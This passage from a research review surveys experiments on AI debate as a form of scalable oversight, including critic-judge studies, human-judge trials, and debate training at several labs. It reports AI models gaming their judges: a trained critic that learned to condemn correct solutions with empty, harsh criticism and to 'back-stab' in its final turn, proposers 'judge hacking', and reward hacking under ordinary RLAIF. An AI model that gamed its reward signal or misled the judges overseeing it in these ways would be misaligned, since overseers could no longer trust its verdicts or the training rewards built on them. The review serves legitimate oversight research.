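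Hiding the story lets the debaters supply facts that the judge can't work out by thinking. If the question is why a character left home, one genuine quotation may settle it. In a debate about a programming problem that the judge can read in full, the debaters can offer only reasoning. If debate helps when the text is hidden, the reason may be that debaters are good at finding passages, rather than that argument helps a judge think. The design is still realistic for some uses, since nobody would read all 1,000 pages of the dam report before judging a debate about it. But it is a poor guide to how a judge would cope with a proof that is fully visible but too hard to follow.

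### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the case where nothing is hidden. Elasky and Nakasako work at Palaestra Research, and Goyal is independent. None of them wrote the 2018 papers, but they built on debate software by Samuel Arnesen, who had worked with Michael, and Zachary Kenton advised them on one of the main rules.

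That rule concerns who takes which side. In their game, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and declares whether it agrees. Both then make two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The team had first tried two proposers, which is closer to the 2018 rules. It dropped that design because the judge scored each debater only on its own answer, which gave the debaters no reason to engage with each other.

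They applied the same principle to consultancy. In earlier studies, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. They instead had the consultant write and defend its own solution.

The problems were 976 programming contest tasks, with hidden tests to decide whether a program works, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one colored grid into another. An earlier trial used a different collection, BigCodeBench. In that trial, judges approved 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% after seeing the program alone. The team traced this to tests that contradicted the instructions, and later found problems in 646 of the collection's 1,140 tasks.

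Proposers were usually right, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by approving everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, that judge is 60.8% accurate without catching a single mistake. The team therefore used a measure called macro-F1. It scores the judge once on picking out correct solutions and once on picking out wrong ones, then averages the two. Each score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of solutions the judge puts in a group that belong there) and recall (the share of those that belong there that it finds). The judge who approves everything gets 37.8 out of 100. These are the results for the five pairings of debater and judge:

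| Debater / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

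Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. With the Gemini models, for example, the share of all solutions that were wrong but approved fell from 18.3% to 8.3%. If the verdicts are to serve as rewards, this improvement is more useful than rejecting fewer correct solutions.

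One of the programming tasks shows how a critic can help. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program also accepted totals of 3 and 4. Without a debate, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement, found that they worked and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the minimum was wrong. The judge then worked out a test case that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

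In the three pairings that gained, the rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the solution and the first critique agreed with judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. With the larger Qwen pair, a single critique cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with 3.5 cents for consultancy and 6 cents for a full debate. For a builder who only wants better labels from existing models, one critique is enough, which settles the 2018 paper's open question of how many turns to have. This doesn't show that further turns are useless in Debate, since these problems may have needed only one good objection.

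### How much of the gain is real?

The wording of the judge's instructions accounts for about half of debate's gain over consultancy in the larger Qwen pair. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to demand a concrete case where the program fails. In consultancy, where the judge hears only one side, it sometimes responded by inventing bugs in correct programs. Removing these instructions raised the consultancy score from 69.2 to 77.4 and barely changed the debate score, so the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. The same change lowered every score for the gpt-oss judge, partly because it stopped writing its verdicts in the required format. A comparison that uses only one prompt could therefore give a misleading estimate of how much debate helps.

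A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to the use of macro-F1, because it favors judges who approve and reject about equally often, and consultancy makes judges approve more. Suppose half of all solutions are correct and two judges decide at random. A judge that approves half of them scores 50, while one that approves 90% scores about 40. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal replied in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that this effect would explain only about one of the larger Qwen pair's 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose in the three pairings that had gained, by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 percentage points. This answers the objection for those pairings, though the gains are smaller than the headline figures.

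The same post, from June 2026, adds three pairings on mathematics. Debate beat consultancy in two of them, bringing the total to five gains in eight tests. The mathematics results are weaker than they look. With the gpt-oss models, debate scored 74.6 and consultancy 68.2, but the judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution. The consultant had misled the judge, and the critic only brought the score back to about that level, which a comparison between debate and consultancy alone would not have shown.

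### What the critic has to be good at

Elasky and colleagues propose that, for a critic to help, it must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check its claims instead of just summarizing them.

The evidence for the first part is good, considering that it comes from five pairings. By the team's published counts, the critic scored roughly 12 to 20 points higher than the unaided judge in the three pairings where debate helped. With the smaller Qwen pair the difference was under one point, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge. The team also replaced the judge of the larger Qwen debates with the same model that had played the critic, so the critic had little to add. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt it was too small to distinguish from zero. A more obvious predictor,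 whether the debater is better at checking solutions than at producing them, failed because this was true in all five pairings, including the two where debate didn't help.

For the second part, the team had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the pairings that gained, judges who reached correct verdicts had almost always checked. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% in debates. In one debate, the critic pointed out that a program fails when the input is 0. The judge replied with a table that wrongly stated that the program treats 0 as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

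It is less clear that checking made the difference. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so the results can't separate them. The gpt-oss judge lost nothing by ignoring its critic, which was no better than the judge. The judges that supposedly checked seem to have followed the critic closely. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the team writes that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping".

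This matters more for safety than for the quality of labels. A judge who follows the critic is only as reliable as the critic, and the critic here was a strong model with no incentive to lie. The reader who questioned the measure said the set-up sounded like a "scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial. Their results support using a second model to check the first, but don't show whether a judge can learn the truth from two models when one is trying to mislead.

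Elasky and colleagues published their prompts, saved outputs and analysis scripts, so other teams can repeat the work. They estimate that rerunning every debate and consultancy in the original five pairings from the saved solutions would cost about $830. They recommend first measuring, on one's own tasks, whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic, which requires a set of problems with known answers.

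### People judging unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues, a group based mainly at universities in Argentina, released a study with 507 human participants. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten areas of science and technology that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government paid for research into such flights and then gave up on them as unworkable.

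Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound. The percentages in the last four rows include what people decided together, or after talking to others:

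| Percentage correct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| Debate, majority vote of three people | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

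The gains from debate alone and from the two kinds of vote are statistically significant. Of the 92 people in debate, 19 switched to the true statement and 4 switched away from it. Of the 80 people in consultancy, about as many switched to the true statement as away from it. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. A developer who treated confidence as a sign of quality would have preferred consultancy.

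By chance, the 92 people in the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which left them more room to improve. They finished with 53 correct answers, which is not clearly better than guessing. The two groups ended about nine points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people. There is therefore better evidence that debate moves people toward the truth than that it makes their final answers reliable.

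Voting looks more promising, but Carro and colleagues formed the 72 groups of three afterwards, from people who had happened to read the same debate, including some from other parts of the study. People who discussed the debate with others became more confident but not more accurate. They were 63.0% correct before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Why did people gain when models didn't?

The researchers gave the same debates to language models. Without any instructions about what to believe, they did as follows:

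| Percentage correct | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Every large model in the table was far more accurate than people, both before and after the debate, although the study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, could give the impression that people are the better judges. These models had little left to learn, because the facts were probably in their training data.

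This suggests that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge doesn't have, an explanation Carro and colleagues also favor. For someone who has never heard of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, Claude's knowledge of it is like a text the judge can't see. One debater mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, which almost settles the matter. A model judge that already knows this gains nothing from reading it, and may be misled by a fluent argument for the other side. The explanation also fits the model judges that did gain from debate in Khan and colleagues' study, since they hadn't read the story either.

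The researchers instructed models to hold false beliefs so that they would start out wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions were to answer from an assigned point of view but to change position if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its answer may therefore have been following instructions, unlike a person who really doesn't know the facts.

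Missing information can't fully explain the results, because Gemma had plenty to learn and still got worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. If so, Gemma was too weak and Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater in ability. They call this explanation tentative because they didn't deliberately vary the gap in ability. It also doesn't fit the human judges well, since they presumably know less than Gemma about these topics but coped better with the arguments. Models may instead lack practice at judging, because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly.

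Elasky and colleagues' study with code and puzzles measures something different, so it doesn't contradict these results. Its critic took whichever side it believed, and its judge could test each objection against the problem. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always defended a falsehood, and a judge who didn't know the facts had no way to look them up. Both studies indicate that debaters have to offer something the judge lacks. Neither shows whether people would judge code better than models, because neither had people judge it.

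Carro and colleagues also tested the proposal that a diverse jury could guard against errors that judges share. Panels of seven copies of one model got slightly worse after discussing a debate. Panels of seven drawn from different models, with different assigned personalities, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the uniform panels, judges tended to join the majority whether it was right or wrong, and a correct minority gave in more often than a mistaken one. The researchers changed the models and the personalities together, so it isn't clear which helped. Their code, data and prompts are public, so another team could test each change separately.

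### A judge who knows what the model thinks

In most debate experiments, each side is equally likely to be right. But a person checking a real system usually knows which answer the system gave and that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how this knowledge affects people's judgment.

The study's 192 participants each answered four questions, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model, which they knew was right most but not all of the time. The model's own first answer was correct for exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read arguments by the model for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

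People who read both arguments got 73% right and the others got 69%, a difference too small to count as a benefit. Accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. People who read both arguments were generally less inclined to adopt the model's answer, and they did better on the questions it got wrong. Since the model was wrong only a quarter of the time, this made little difference overall.

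Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the sandwiching trial in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people alone. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question its supervisor can.

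Every debate experiment should therefore include a comparison with accepting the model's answer. Participants in Carro and colleagues' study would have been right about 85% of the time if they had just asked Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 57.6% after a debate. Debate is meant to work without trusting the model, so this doesn't refute it. But someone choosing between the two today would get more correct answers by asking the model, as long as it is honest. A fair test of Debate should also keep the judge from learning which answer the model would give on its own.

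### Stronger debaters, and debaters with no reason to win

If a judge copes with today's debaters, will it cope with stronger ones? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to answer this with a rating system from chess. At MIT, they had about 15 models act as judges and as debaters in every combination, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. If the judge's rating is *J* and the debaters' rating is *D*, the predicted chance that the judge picks the right side is

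1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

A judge with an equal rating has a 50% chance, and one rated 400 points lower has a chance of about 9%. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

On TruthfulQA questions, which cover common misconceptions, models that were stronger overall were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at beating a judge. The researchers expected the debating result, because the same model argues both sides and any extra skill helps the false side as much as the true one. The result is encouraging for Debate, but less so than Khan and colleagues' finding that better debaters made judges more accurate. On BoolQ, another question set, stronger models were hardly better in either role.

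Engels and colleagues used these trends to calculate a success rate of 51.7% for Debate when the supervised system is 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability. The other three games reached at most 13.5%. The 51.7% is a modeled chance of success, not a measured accuracy, for a chain of supervision in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed. The models listed in their post on the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, span only 274 points, so the figure extrapolates beyond anything they tested. Taken at face value, it means that supervision would fail about half the time. The code is public, so a team could rerun the calculation with current models.

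The estimate assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, which existing models tend not to do. Developers train them to be truthful, so a model told to defend a false statement may drift toward a reworded version of the true one. Carro and colleagues had to add a rule requiring each debater to keep a consistent position. They acknowledge that their results concern typical false claims, not the worst ones a debater could find. Michael said in his talk that models weren't very good at debating or judging, and he expected making Debate competitive to take as much investment as developers already put into RLHF.

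A flat trend for untrained debaters is weak evidence about trained ones, because an experiment with fixed debaters reveals only by chance which false claims a particular judge accepts.

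## Debate training by small independent teams

Irving and colleagues intended Debate as a training method, but few researchers trained models with it in the years after 2018. Ansh Radhakrishnan trained language models to debate in 2023 and found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first gain. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge then picked the right answer four percentage points more often, while training a consultant the same way brought no improvement.

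Better evidence seems to explain this gain more than better rebuttals. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading side by side the cases of two consultants who had not seen each other's. Single-turn debates, which allowed no rebuttals, helped the judge as much as two-turn debates. The central claim of 2018 is about refuting lies, so this result supports it only indirectly.

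Arnesen and colleagues also assigned each debater an answer to defend, so one side always had to argue for a wrong answer. Developers mainly want better answers, but this training could improve only the arguments.

### Propose, critique, decide

In 2026 Lennie Wells and Joan Velja trained a model that chose its own answer. They did this in MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Neither of their mentors co-wrote the 2018 paper.

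The debaters were two copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and they argued about competition mathematics. Wells and Velja called their rules "propose-critique-decide". The longer version goes like this:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique.
3. The proposer replies.
4. The critic responds one last time.
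5. The judge, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, decides whether the solution is valid. It has no answer key.

The shorter version ends after the first critique. In both versions, the critic loses whatever the proposer gains, and training changes the debaters but not the judge.

Wells and Velja used one proposed solution and a critic, instead of the two proposals in the 2018 game, because two copies of one model often produced essentially the same solution and then either agreed or argued about details that didn't matter. A critic guarantees a disagreement. But when the solution is correct, the critic, unlike a debater in the 2018 game, can win only by getting the judge to reject it.

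Wells and Velja compared these debates with two kinds of training that had no critic. In the first, which they called consultancy, the judge's verdict on the proposer's solution was the reward. This is ordinary RLAIF, and the proposer did not have to defend a wrong answer. In the second, the reward came from the true answers. They expected consultancy to do worst, because its rewards came from a weak judge, and training with the true answers to do best.

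### Better answers, worse verdicts

The results matched this expectation. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run, and both kinds of debate performed better than consultancy but worse than training on true answers. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the four methods performed about the same. That judge could distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its accuracy.

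Wells and Velja's main measure was the proposer's accuracy, which alone would not have revealed that the judge was getting worse. In the longer debates, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less reliable after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge changed in the same direction, but more slowly.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeating that it was incomplete or inadequate without identifying a real mistake. In the longer version, the critic often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and Velja called these tactics the "spurious-critique" and "back-stab" strategies.

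How could the answers improve while the verdicts got worse? Let *f* again be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a correct answer earns 1 − *m* on average and a wrong one earns *f*. Correct answers therefore pay better as long as

*m* + *f* < 1.

Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge rejects 80% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones. A correct answer then gets an average reward of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.05, so training still favors correct answers. But the critic is also rewarded for closing this gap, and if the judge ends up rejecting everything, all answers get the same reward and the proposer can't learn from it.

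Learning from such a small difference also depends on how attempts are grouped, which the 2018 paper doesn't mention. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for a group of eight attempts at the same question. Wells and Velja put the proposer's attempts in one group and the critic's in another. In the example, if half the proposer's answers are correct, its average reward is 0.125, and a typical correct answer is 0.075 above it. If the two roles shared a group, the average would always be 0.5, because the two rewards in each debate add up to 1. Training would then push the model away from nearly everything the proposer wrote, and the slight preference for correct answers would be harder to distinguish from noise. Small trials suggested that separate groups helped.

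Wells and Velja blame the rules for the empty criticism, because the critic always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, never gains by being honest, and speaks last. They expect the same behavior with other models and tasks. Like Irving and colleagues in 2018, they suggest simultaneous statements, in their case for the final turn. They also suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. Kenton and colleagues instead limited the length of critiques in their training. Wells and Velja don't know whether such repairs would make the rules robust or whether subtler tactics would keep appearing, as they did for the team at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020.

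The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than the empty criticism. It comes from one run of each method, and Wells and Velja had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. The debaters' prompts also asked them to seek the truth, and nobody tested debate without that request. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why Wells and Velja limited each piece of writing, including the private reasoning, to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to work within that limit. The empty criticism appeared with both judges, and anyone can read it in the transcripts the team published for 20 questions at six points in training.

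### Imitating training by choosing the best attempts

Dewi Gould and others at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that shared a mentor with Wells and Velja, looked for a cheaper way to find out where training would lead. Their models don't learn anything. Instead, the researchers collect many attempts and calculate what would happen if each player used only the attempts that worked best on the judge. For each question, the method has five steps:

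1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. The judge, the open model Qwen3.6-35B, reads a solution with one critique and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "yes".
3. For each solution, the researchers calculate the average score it would get from a critic that writes *m* critiques and keeps the most damaging one.
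4. They calculate how likely each solution is to be chosen by a proposer that writes *n* solutions and keeps the one with the best score from step 3.
5. They use an answer key to find the chance that the chosen solution is correct.

Here *m* is a number of critiques, not the judge's error rate. The researchers don't have to draw new samples for each value of *n*. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom out of 50, the chance that it is the best of *n* random draws is

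(*r*/50)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The chance of getting the top solution is 2% when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. Raising *n* therefore imitates training the proposer for longer, and raising *m* does the same for the critic. This separates the effect of having a critic from the effect of training one, which self-play mixes together.

The team used 28 questions in three areas: programming contests, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and mathematical proofs that the program Lean can check. It chose questions that Sonnet had solved in one to four of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement. The headline figure covers only the 10 programming questions, with *n* up to 20.

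Without a critic, selecting solutions the judge liked made the judge approve more often but made the programs less accurate, a failure called judge hacking. With one critique added, the judge approved less often and accuracy rose. A rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy further. The extra text alone doesn't explain these gains, because Sonnet did less well when it spent a similar number of tokens thinking about its solution instead.

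The other two areas show how much the effect of debate depends on the task. On the puzzles, choosing the solutions the judge preferred raised accuracy by about 20 points, even without a critic. On the Lean proofs, a critique helped, but a rebuttal made the judge more approving and the chosen proofs less accurate. Extra thinking helped more than debate. The team saw broadly the same pattern with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved sometimes but not always.

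### Does the critic need training?

Making the critic choose its most damaging critique added almost nothing in any of the three areas. In the headline figure, the small gains from choosing the best critiques and rebuttals were not statistically significant. If this also holds in real training, a developer could prompt a fixed critic and train only the proposer. That would save money and avoid the empty criticism that Wells and Velja found, but it would remove the self-play central to the 2018 proposal.

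Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim to have settled this. Adding a critic and a rebuttal brought accuracy close to its maximum on two of the three sets, which left a better critic little room to improve it. The estimates also become noisier as *m* grows, because they depend on fewer critiques. The "fixed" critic in these calculations is an average over 50 critiques of each solution, while each of Wells and Velja's debates had only one line of criticism. According to a follow-up posted under the study, this averaging accounts for most of the benefit of extra critiques, and choosing the harshest one matters little except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

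Choosing among critiques sometimes made a clear difference on individual questions. It helped on five of the 10 programming questions, where the critic could sometimes find an input on which the program failed. One of these questions asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with *N* branches of length *M*. The program used a formula that fits the example in the problem statement but is wrong in general. For two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. One critic tried this case, also got 6, and moved on to vaguer complaints. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic said the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

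The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and then an average of four to cross to the other. The critic was right that the program fails on this input, but it misstated what the program should have printed, and the judge accepted the false figure. The team still presents this as a successful counterexample. A judge that answers with one word can't work through such a claim before ruling on it. When the team let the judge reason first, the team's conclusions about training the critic stayed the same, but that test compared averages and doesn't show whether the judge caught errors like this one.

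On another question, the critic correctly suspected that a search method could miss the best value, but even its strongest critique didn't include an input that made the program fail. Selecting more strongly for damaging critiques lowered accuracy on this question. The team had turned off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money, so critics worked out their objections in front of the judge. They often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. A critic may fall short of that simply because its private reasoning was turned off to save money.

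These results don't contradict those of Wells and Velja. Choosing the best of 20 attempts can only find tactics that a model already uses now and then, while reinforcement learning can build up a tactic that was very rare at the start. The calculation also treats each question separately, so it can't reward a trick, such as condemning every solution in the same harsh terms, for working everywhere. A team could use best-of-20 selection, which takes less compute, to discard rules that fail even under light optimization pressure, but rules that pass would still need to be tested in a training run.

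### What such a project costs

Wells and Velja used Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*, Tinker runs training jobs on the company's computers and uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker opened to everyone that December, so a team no longer needs its own hardware to train a model of this size. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* recommends mixture-of-experts models, which cost less because they use only part of the network for each token. Qwen3-30B is one of these models.

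Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, or 512 debates. Wells and Velja estimate that each step cost about $2.50, or about $250 for a run of 100 steps. Comparing four methods with three runs of each would cost about $3,000, and using a larger or newer model could cost ten times as much. Their first estimate was much too low because they forgot that each question needs eight debates. They have since left Tinker for a set-up that they can make faster and cheaper.

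In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou, two Harvard students, describe an unsuccessful attempt to train prover-estimator debate from its published description. They started with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used stronger models to judge the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. They attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, not to scale. But in their own transcript, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, which may be a simpler explanation. They had also replaced the estimator's reward in the game with direct training on the stronger models' verdicts. The failure of this set-up is therefore weak evidence about the protocol.

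| Team | Models trained | Where the work ran | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4-Turbo as judge | New York University's computing center and OpenAI's fine-tuning service | About 15,000 pairs of speeches |
| Wells and Velja | Qwen3-30B | Tinker | About $250 per run |
| Arcadia Alignment | None | Anthropic's paid interface, with rented or owned chips for the judge | About $500 per question |
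| Guan and Hou | Llama 1B, 3B and 8B | Mainly one Nvidia A100 chip | Four days for 120 rounds with the 8B model |

Imitating training was also expensive. With rebuttals, each question took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet, so the 28 main questions would cost roughly $14,000, enough to pay for more than 50 of Wells and Velja's training runs. Each further turn of debate would multiply the number of calls again. The method is cheap only compared with training a model as strong as Sonnet, which outsiders can't do.

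Practical constraints also limit the choice of judge. Arcadia Alignment needed access to the probability the judge assigned to its answer, which ruled out many commercial models. Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4-Turbo on earlier human verdicts because, before this training, it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Wells and Velja now think that developers may use their most capable model as the judge, which would make experiments with a deliberately weak judge a poor guide.

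A new team can start from the code and prompts that all three of the larger projects released. Finding suitable questions may be harder. The questions need answers that a program can check, they must be difficult enough that the model can still improve, and debates about them should be short enough to fit the team's budget. Wells and Velja found that developers had already trained their models heavily on many otherwise suitable question collections, and they asked readers to suggest others.

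## Debate training at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues, a team of eleven at Google DeepMind, reported training a Gemini model by debate. None of them wrote the 2018 papers, but Jonah Brown-Cohen had designed later protocols with Irving, and Rohin Shah had argued about the theory with Demski. They tested whether an opponent can stop a model from learning to fool the judge that sets its reward. Carro and colleagues call the result the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF.

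### Two roles for one model

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Half were used for training and half for testing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training, from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

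Kenton and colleagues compared three protocols:

- **Answer only.** Alice reasons in private and then writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. This is ordinary RLAIF.
- **Answer and critique.** Bob reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique before the judge decides.
- **Answer, critique and rebuttal.** Alice also replies to Bob.

For each exchange, the judge gives eight independent verdicts. Alice's reward *r* is the share that favor her, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. Averaging makes the reward less noisy than a single verdict would be. Critiques and rebuttals have a word limit, and a player who exceeds it loses points.

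The 2018 paper calls for self-play but doesn't explain how to train a language model on one turn of a longer exchange. The team used a method it calls "prefix-then-diverge":

1. Pick one turn at random, for example Bob's critique.
2. Have the model write the turns before it once.
3. Have the model write several versions of the chosen turn.
4. Play out the rest of the debate for each version and collect the verdicts.
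5. Make the versions that earned more reward more likely, and leave the other turns alone.

All the critiques in a group therefore respond to the same solution. In Wells and Velja's set-up, the critic's eight attempts responded to eight different solutions, so a critique could score well just because the solution was bad. With one critique per debate, about half of each batch trains the model as Alice and the rest trains it as Bob. Both halves update the same weights, and the model's role is set only by its instructions.

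### A slightly higher peak that lasted

The researchers also trained the model with the true answers as the reward, to estimate what a perfect judge could achieve. These are the peak accuracies on the test problems:

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, answer only | 3 | 72.6 |
| Judge, answer and critique | 4 | 74.7 |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3 |

Before rounding, accuracy was 77.30% with true answers, 74.74% with debate, and 72.63% with ordinary RLAIF. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 percentage points that ordinary RLAIF lost by relying on the judge, or 45%.

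This percentage is uncertain because it is a ratio of two small differences and the top figure comes from a single run. At the lower end of the researchers' estimate for that run, 75.85%, the share recovered would be 66%. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

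Kenton and colleagues consider the higher peak less important than what happened afterwards. In ordinary RLAIF, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. A developer could get the full 72.6% from ordinary RLAIF only by stopping at its peak, which can't be found without an answer key, and anyone with an answer key would train on it directly. On a task without one, the practical comparison is between debate's plateau and the accuracy ordinary RLAIF has fallen to by the time the developer stops.

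The judge's verdicts followed the same pattern. To measure their quality, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts and *FN* the correct ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

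Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 78% and its MCC is 0.44. If Alice's tricks lead it to accept 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 72%, but its MCC falls to 0.20. The MCC also falls if Bob persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so a drop in MCC can be a sign of hacking by either player. The judge's MCC fell steadily in ordinary RLAIF and held up much longer with debate.

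Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Her solutions therefore changed more slowly under debate, which could by itself delay hacking. The researchers report no ordinary RLAIF run at the lower rate, so their results can't separate the effect of the opponent from that of slower training. The best evidence that the opponent mattered is that Alice ended up behaving differently.

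### What Alice and Bob learned

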